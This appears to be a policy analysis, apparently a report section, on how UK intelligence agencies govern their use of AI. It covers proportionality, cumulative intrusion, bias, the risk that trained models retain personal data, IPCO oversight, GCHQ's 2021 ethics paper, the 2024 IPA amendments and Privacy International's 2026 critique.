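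The fourth question is how the harm the agency is likely to prevent compares with the effect on callers, including anyone it pursues because of a transcription error. Babuta and colleagues suggest that the agencies may even have a duty to adopt better technology, because the Convention obliges states to protect people from certain risks to life. Duroy and Scheinin think it absurd to infer that a state has a weaker duty to respect people's rights because it also has a duty to protect them. The danger to life should count in the comparison, but the agency must still show that the software works and that nothing less intrusive would do.

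### Combined systems, profiles and bias

Assessing tools one at a time can miss their combined effect on privacy. Suppose one program transcribes calls, another identifies the speakers' voices and a third matches their names with travel records. Each may seem only modestly intrusive, but together they could show whom a person met, where and why. Babuta and colleagues call this "cumulative intrusion" and repeat a comparison with environmental damage, where each source may be hard to detect but the total is serious. They wanted the agencies to monitor the combined effect of their systems. Janjeva and colleagues later proposed a basic method: count the automated systems in use each year, measure how fast data processing is growing and map which systems feed others.

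Babuta and colleagues also thought that algorithmic profiling, in which software builds a detailed picture of a person, might be more intrusive than manual analysis. Profiling may be unfair too. Critics of police prediction software argue that it overestimates the risk from certain racial groups, sometimes because postcodes stand in for race.

People usually answer concerns about algorithmic bias by pointing out that human judgement is biased too. Babuta and colleagues mention more than 180 known cognitive biases, and quote the political scientist Helen Margetts, who credits machine learning with exposing bias "which has always been there". They accept the point but note that legal safeguards against human bias have developed over many years, and that there are no equivalent safeguards for algorithms. They therefore recommend checking for unfair discrimination at every stage of a project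 and recruiting development teams from varied backgrounds. Human bias is a good reason to measure bias, but not to assume that a particular tool is fairer than an agency's analysts.

### Whether a trained model still holds its training data

After an agency deletes a dataset, a model trained on it may still contain some of the information. In a "model inversion" attack, someone uses the model to estimate its training data. A "membership inference" attack reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which can be damaging in itself if the data covers, for example, patients at a clinic.

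Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued in 2018 that a model is itself a set of personal data if attacks on it can reveal information about people in its training data, much like records with the names replaced by codes. Mark Leiser and Francien Dechesne replied that a model contains only numerical correlations and that a skilled human, not the model, would do the identifying. Babuta and colleagues do not take a side, but they think outside attacks are less likely on a model that an agency keeps in a secure environment.

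That reduces the risk of theft but leaves open how long an agency may keep a model after deleting the data used to train it. An agency could lessen the problem with differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise so that no single record has much effect on the model. The noise may make the model less accurate, and therefore harder to justify under the proportionality test.

### The 2023 framework

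Janjeva and Oswald returned to the subject at CETaS with Muffy Calder, a computer scientist who chairs IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel. Between September 2022 and January 2023, they held interviews and focus groups with 14 people from government agencies and law enforcement, along with lawyers from outside government. They also asked participants to make decisions about intrusion in three fictional scenarios.

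From this and the panel's earlier work they produced a framework for people who build, use, approve or inspect automated tools. It consists of questions under six headings:

| Factor | Examples of what to consider |
|---|---|
| Datasets | How sensitive the data is, how many uninvolved people it covers and whether synthetic data would do |
| Results | Whether the tool produces far more results than before, and whether they lead to further collection |
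| Human inspection | When a person first checks the results, and whether there are too many to check |
| Tool design | Known biases, and how long the tool can run before it needs retraining |
| Data management | Who has access, and when the agency deletes the data |
| Timelines and resources | How urgent and serious the threat is, and whether the tool can deliver in time |

The framework does not produce a score or a verdict. Several participants, particularly lawyers, feared that scores would give "false confidence" when so much depends on the circumstances. A technique that makes many errors might be acceptable when an attack is imminent but not in a long investigation. Janjeva and colleagues wanted riskier proposals to receive closer internal scrutiny, but they also cited a 2023 warning from the Investigatory Powers Tribunal that describing a failure as a risk does not excuse an actual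 breach of the law.

They pointed out that an agency may need to collect and keep a lot of personal data to train a system that will later allow it to collect less, a problem the 2020 study had barely discussed. They recommended taking the future reduction into account, but also measuring whether it happens. Otherwise an agency could justify a real intrusion now by promising a reduction that never happens.

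Janjeva and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and included few academics or people without practical experience. They offer the framework's questions as prompts, not a complete list, and did not yet know whether using them led to better decisions. Although participants seldom or never mentioned how intrusion depends on the number of people affected, Janjeva and colleagues included a question about whether the effect is constant, additive or multiplicative.

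The leading British case on that point concerned police use of live facial recognition. Ed Bridges complained that South Wales Police had scanned his face in public in December 2017 and March 2018. In 2020 the Court of Appeal agreed with the police that the effect on him was negligible. It held that a negligible effect does not gain weight because many other people experience it too, and wrote that the balance was "not a question of simple multiplication". This reasoning would stop Liberty from multiplying a slight intrusion by a million in the invented example. Janjeva and colleagues report the objection that the reasoning overlooks the difference between watching a person and surveilling a whole population. They also contrast it with the IPA, which gives bulk personal datasets special treatment because most of the people in them are of no interest to the agencies.

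Bridges still won his appeal on other grounds. The court found that the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the police had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The finding on bias supports the 2020 study's advice to test for discrimination throughout a project.

### What the public thinks

The 2020 study included no survey of the public, although GCHQ had said it wanted public consent. Powell, Oswald and Janjeva supplied one in *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (2025). The polling company Savanta interviewed 3,035 British adults online in October and November 2024, plus a separately weighted group of 519 people aged 18 to 24 (*Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security*, 2025). The press reported the total of 3,554, but only the larger group represents adults of all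 ages. A citizens' panel of 33 people discussed the issues in more depth.

Powell and colleagues found strong overall public support for the agencies' use of data. Biometric Update's *8 in 10 Brits support biometrics, personal data collection for national security* reports that 79% supported it for investigating terrorism and serious crime. Support was significantly lower among young and vulnerable adults, and for work other than live operations. The public did not see automated processing as inherently less intrusive than human processing, and cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about privacy. This doesn't settle the legal question, but it suggests that an agency will not win consent just by promising that no person will look at the data.

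This support also comes from a public that knows little about the agencies' work. According to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*, 61% of respondents understood it "slightly" or "not at all", and only 7% understood it "a lot". *Trust without knowledge?* (Hiscoke, Ward and Lomas, 2025) also found high trust alongside low knowledge. Powell and colleagues expect trust to rise if more people learn how oversight works. They may be right about oversight, but Computer Weekly also reported that people became more concerned when they learned about particular activities, such as collecting facial recognition data.

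Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, chaired the panel discussion of these findings. He warned that AI could allow investigations to cover "far more individuals than was ever previously possible", which would raise concerns about privacy, proportionality and collateral intrusion. In the example of the stored calls, cheap transcription would let the agency search ten million recordings instead of one million, even if its analysts still opened only 500.

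## What rules and oversight the study proposed, and what the agencies did with them

Agency staff who must decide whether an AI tool intrudes too far need rules for deciding and someone to check the result. Babuta and colleagues thought the existing guidance gave staff little help because it mostly set out principles, such as fairness and accountability, without explaining how to act on them. Their annex lists 19 examples of such guidance from governments, international bodies and companies such as Google and Microsoft. They also feared that staff unsure of the limits would avoid newer methods that might work better.

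The list is more mixed than this verdict suggests. The Treasury's *Aqua Book*, for instance, is a general manual on the quality of government analysis, and the US Defense Department's AI strategy encourages experiment and risk-taking. Algocare, which turns public law and human rights principles into practical questions for police forces, was closest to what the authors wanted. The National Police Chiefs' Council had adopted it, and the authors suggested it as a starting point for the agencies. The study mentions only in a footnote that Oswald was the lead author of the article that introduced Algocare.

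### What the authors proposed

Babuta and colleagues wanted guidance specific to national security, with standard processes for weighing the risks and benefits of an AI system for as long as an agency used it. At the start of each project, the agency would assess how it might affect privacy and human rights and decide how much oversight it needed. The agency would also have to test whether the tool worked in live operations and agree on standard terms for reporting error rates to analysts.

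Senior managers would remain accountable for the systems they approved, so they would need to understand each method's limitations. Technical staff would have to explain error rates and confidence intervals clearly enough for managers to do this. The authors also worried about "responsibilisation", in which an organisation leaves individual users to work out what is ethical. They proposed a workplace where staff felt able to make such judgements and discuss them openly, though this is harder for an inspector to check than a test result.

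IPCO would remain the main overseer outside the agencies. The study recommended that it have enough technical expertise and information to judge new technology, and suggested that it bring in outside experts to discuss AI in confidence. IPCO was short of staff at the time. Its inspectorate had reached full strength only in January 2019, and IPCO still lacked a full team at the end of that year. The study also urged the agencies to listen to civil society groups and share their technical knowledge with the rest of government.

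These proposals are sensible but vague. Babuta and colleagues did not say who should write the guidance, when it should be ready or what should happen to an agency that ignored it.

### The "agile approach" and its main weakness

Babuta and colleagues preferred an "agile approach within the existing oversight regime" to new layers of approval, fearing that too many would stifle innovation and leave the agencies unable to keep up with new threats. The agencies and their overseers would try to anticipate what new AI could do and adjust their processes accordingly. There is also a practical case for using the existing regime, since IPCO's inspectors already examined the agencies' records, whereas a new AI regulator would need the same security clearances and would often look at the same operations.

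The weakness is that the agencies would judge much of their own conduct, including how much oversight each project needed. If engineers described a new profiling tool as a small upgrade to an existing search system, it might get only a light internal review, and IPCO's inspectors might never think to ask about it. The study did not propose requiring the agencies to tell IPCO about significant new AI systems, which would have met much of this objection. Jane Duncan, in *We need to stop the spies abusing Silicon Valley’s runaway AI*, argues more generally that it is "too risky" to leave intelligence agencies to police themselves on AI.

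MI5's record lends the objection some support. In June 2019 IPCO reprimanded MI5 for "unlawful" handling of personal data. Babuta and colleagues mentioned this, but also quoted IPCO as saying that October that it was "impressed" by how quickly and seriously MI5 had responded. Liberty and Privacy International brought a case over the failures to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which ruled in January 2023 that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019 because it had not followed the legal safeguards on reviewing and deleting it. The tribunal also found that the Home Office had failed to make adequate enquiries from December 2016.

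The ruling is consistent with IPCO's praise, which was for the fixes MI5 made after the failures. But the failures had lasted more than four years, even though MI5 had internal compliance processes of the sort the study wanted the agencies to use for AI.

IPCO reported further problems in 2026. *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) describes "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct in a case about an informant, in which the High Court and the tribunal received false evidence. That October, IPCO disclosed in its annual report for 2025 that GCHQ could not account for thousands of USB sticks, hard drives and other storage devices, some of which may contain data obtained under the IPA. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reports that GCHQ acknowledged its tracking system had not been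 robust enough. Neither case was about AI, but anyone inspecting the agencies' AI systems would also depend on them to keep good records and answer questions truthfully.

### GCHQ's 2021 paper on AI ethics

GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security* came out in February 2021, ten months after the study. GCHQ wrote that its design of AI systems "takes into account" RUSI's findings, and it cited the study when it adopted augmented intelligence. Several other passages are also close to the study:

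| Subject | Babuta and colleagues, 2020 | GCHQ, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in analysis | Combine information from several sources and flag important items for a person | The same, with credit to "a range of research partners, including RUSI" |
| Uncertainty | Non-technical users should be able to interpret "the margins of error and uncertainty" | Non-technical users should be able to interpret "the margins of error and levels of uncertainty" |
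| Combined systems | A "cumulative intrusion risk" greater than that of "each system in isolation" | The same two phrases, presented as a fear that some people have, without credit to RUSI |
| Necessity and proportionality | Reassess them when applying AI to data already held | Assess them when training or testing AI on operational data, and again when using it for analysis |
| Predicting individuals | Likely to be "of limited value" for assessing threats | AI is not yet good enough to make "independent decisions" from its findings |

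GCHQ was more explicit than the study about training data, and said IPCO could audit its assessments. It also promised a way to refer novel or difficult AI projects upwards for review, a long-term plan for each system, training for staff at all levels and an internal code of practice for its software developers. These measures cover much of what Babuta and colleagues wanted the agencies to do internally.

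In other respects GCHQ promised less. It mentioned cumulative intrusion but did not plan to measure it. It said testing should show that a method was valid and reliable, but did not commit to testing in live operations. It also softened the study's main warning. GCHQ shared the "concerns" of outside experts about predicting what individuals would do, but thought software could learn to identify "valuable behavioural indicators" as long as it did not act on them alone. It suggested, for example, using software to find signs that an adult was grooming a child online.

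### How much GCHQ took from the study

The closest matches in wording, on margins of error and cumulative intrusion, are good evidence of borrowing. It is less certain who borrowed from whom. RUSI had consulted GCHQ staff and revised the text with "project partners", so some of the language may have come from GCHQ.

GCHQ seems to have already agreed with the idea of augmented intelligence, rather than adopted it from the study. Cavan and Killworth had argued in 2019 that AI should support an analyst's judgement, and the study gave GCHQ a convenient name for the idea and an outside authority to cite. GCHQ also knew about necessity and proportionality before the study, since the law already required both. It described the assessments as "already integral" to its staff's work.

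Some of the overlap comes from shared sources. Both papers quote the same sentence from the Committee on Standards in Public Life about why a team from one demographic group is less likely to notice discrimination. GCHQ also credits RUSI with a definition of AI that the study took from Paul Martin's book *The Rules of Security*.

GCHQ gives most of the credit for its ethics framework as a whole to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The institute's 2019 guide to AI ethics is one of the 19 examples in the study's annex, but GCHQ would probably have known about the guide without the study, because it had supported the institute's creation in 2015 and was one of its strategic partners.

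Northumbria University's *Cited in GCHQ report 'Pioneering a New National Security'* lists the 2021 paper as an example of Oswald's research affecting public policy, but offers no evidence beyond the citation itself. The study clearly influenced how GCHQ explained its approach to the public. Outsiders cannot tell whether it also changed how GCHQ builds or uses AI, because the code of practice is internal.

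### From RUSI to CETaS and IPCO

The authors had a more traceable influence through their later work. All three published research through CETaS, which Babuta came to direct. The centre gave them a longer-term base for studying the subject than a single GCHQ commission. They remained fairly close to the agencies, since GCHQ was a partner of the centre's parent institute and commissioned some of its research.

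IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel was working on similar questions. Its *Proportionality Guidelines* (2022) listed factors affecting privacy intrusion for people deciding on warrants to consider. Six months later, Janjeva and colleagues, including the panel's chair, published their CETaS framework. Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, was among those who commented on a draft.

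The panel then developed that framework into IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), a four-page set of questions about each stage in a model's life:

- **Concept:** Is the tool a minor improvement or a step change in scale? Why would AI do better than a program with fixed rules?
- **Development:** Could the agency use less data, or less sensitive data? Where did it come from, and who has to look at it?
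- **Operation:** Does the new data resemble the data used in training? Are results arriving too fast for people to check?
- **Exploitation of results:** Do the results go straight into another model without anyone reviewing them?

The aid is much closer to practical guidance than anything in the 2020 study. Its first question would help when engineers pass off a profiling tool as a small upgrade, and its last gives agencies a way to look for cumulative intrusion. The link to the study is documented but indirect, because the aid cites only the 2023 framework, which two of the study's authors helped to write.

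The aid also has little force. The panel states that it is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality, and that its questions have no correct or incorrect answers. An agency could answer every question badly and still go ahead if it met the legal test.

Five years after the study, IPCO was still finding out how the bodies it oversees used AI. In March 2025, it said it wanted to understand whether AI would allow authorities to investigate more people, and how AI would change the intrusion on targets and others (IPCO, 2025). Inspectors would use these questions as a basis for gathering information.

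IPCO has access to technical expertise, as the authors had wanted, through its Technology Advisory Panel. Computer Weekly describes the panel as six experts, drawn from academics, former spies and technical specialists. But according to IPCO's page on the panel, much of their advice is too sensitive to publish, so the public can see little of what they recommend or whether the agencies follow it.

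Parliament's oversight is weaker still, according to the committee that carries it out. In December 2025 the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025), which the study had named as another overseer, complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its resources and remit, though it welcomed the "first signs of action" to improve them.

### The 2023 review and the 2024 Act

Babuta and colleagues had not asked for new legislation, but Parliament amended the IPA four years later. The process began with a Home Office review of how the Act was working. The review's February 2023 report mentioned AI. Privacy International (2023) noted this in a submission to David Anderson, whom the government had asked to assess its proposals.

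The main proposal concerned bulk personal datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. These include news articles and online encyclopaedias, which are useful for training language software. The agencies considered the existing rules too burdensome for such data. According to Spyscape's *Spy AI*, the agencies' proposals would have replaced a judge's approval with quicker self-authorisation.

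Anderson's *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) endorsed a "light touch" regime, provided that a judicial commissioner approved the datasets, or classes of dataset, it covered. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 largely followed this advice. An agency head can now authorise the use of a dataset under this regime without a minister. A judicial commissioner must approve the decision unless the case is urgent or the dataset belongs to a category that a commissioner has already approved.

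The new regime makes it easier for the agencies to obtain training data. The main risk is that they will define a category too broadly, or overlook how much harmless-looking records reveal when software combines them. Privacy International argued in *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* that the draft codes under the 2024 Act did nothing to limit the "ambiguity and potential for arbitrariness" in the wider system of investigatory powers.

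There is little reason to think the study led to this change. The study noted that AI might need large training datasets but did not suggest a lighter regime for them, and the Home Office's own review is enough to explain the Act. Anderson was also less confident than RUSI's researchers that the existing framework would last, and gave AI as one reason Parliament would need to replace the IPA for the 2030s.

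### Privacy International's 2026 report

Privacy International thinks the existing law is inadequate. On 3 November 2026 it published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, after a year of research into how the agencies use AI and what rules apply. It believes they are probably using AI to summarise and translate documents, find important information, analyse sentiment and profile people. It thinks AI can probably also help them map relationships, predict movements and choose targets.

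Privacy International openly admits that much of this is inference. Freedom of information law does not cover the agencies. The charity therefore relied on public statements by their directors and on what police forces and foreign agencies do, as it explained in *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*

The evidence that the agencies use AI is stronger for summarising and finding information than for profiling and prediction. In a longer article, also called *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, the charity quotes a 2024 statement by the heads of MI6 and the CIA that they used AI for tasks "from summarisation to ideation" and for finding key information in large amounts of data. The claim that the agencies use it for profiling and prediction rests more on comparison with other organisations. The article also mentions a contract with Amazon to host the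 agencies' data, which the Financial Times reported in 2021. The contract suggests the agencies have the computing power for profiling and prediction, but does not show that they do either.

Privacy International suspects that AI is moving the agencies from investigating known threats towards predicting unknown ones. If so, the agencies may be doing what Babuta and colleagues advised against, but the charity has not shown this.

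Privacy International's legal argument is less speculative. The agencies can claim exemptions from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, so more of the protection depends on the IPA. Privacy International thinks the Act is poorly suited to systems that retain information from their training data and whose reasoning nobody can follow. This is a serious problem for the study's "agile approach", which can work only if the existing rules cover the risks that AI creates.

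Privacy International recommends strengthening some safeguards and banning certain uses of AI, especially in automated decision-making. GCHQ should be able to accept a ban on letting software alone choose whom to investigate, since it has already said that its analysts will make such decisions. It would find a general ban on automated decisions harder to accept, because it wants some cyber defences to block attacks faster than a person could approve the response.

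A week after the report came out, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, defended Britain's investigatory powers at a conference in London. EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) reports that he argued they support public safety and cited more than 350,000 authorisations for targeted data in 2025. It adds that IPCO classed four errors as serious that year. Those figures are reassuring about the errors that came to light, but they don't address Privacy International's complaint, because an agency can use AI too intrusively without making an error under the present rules.
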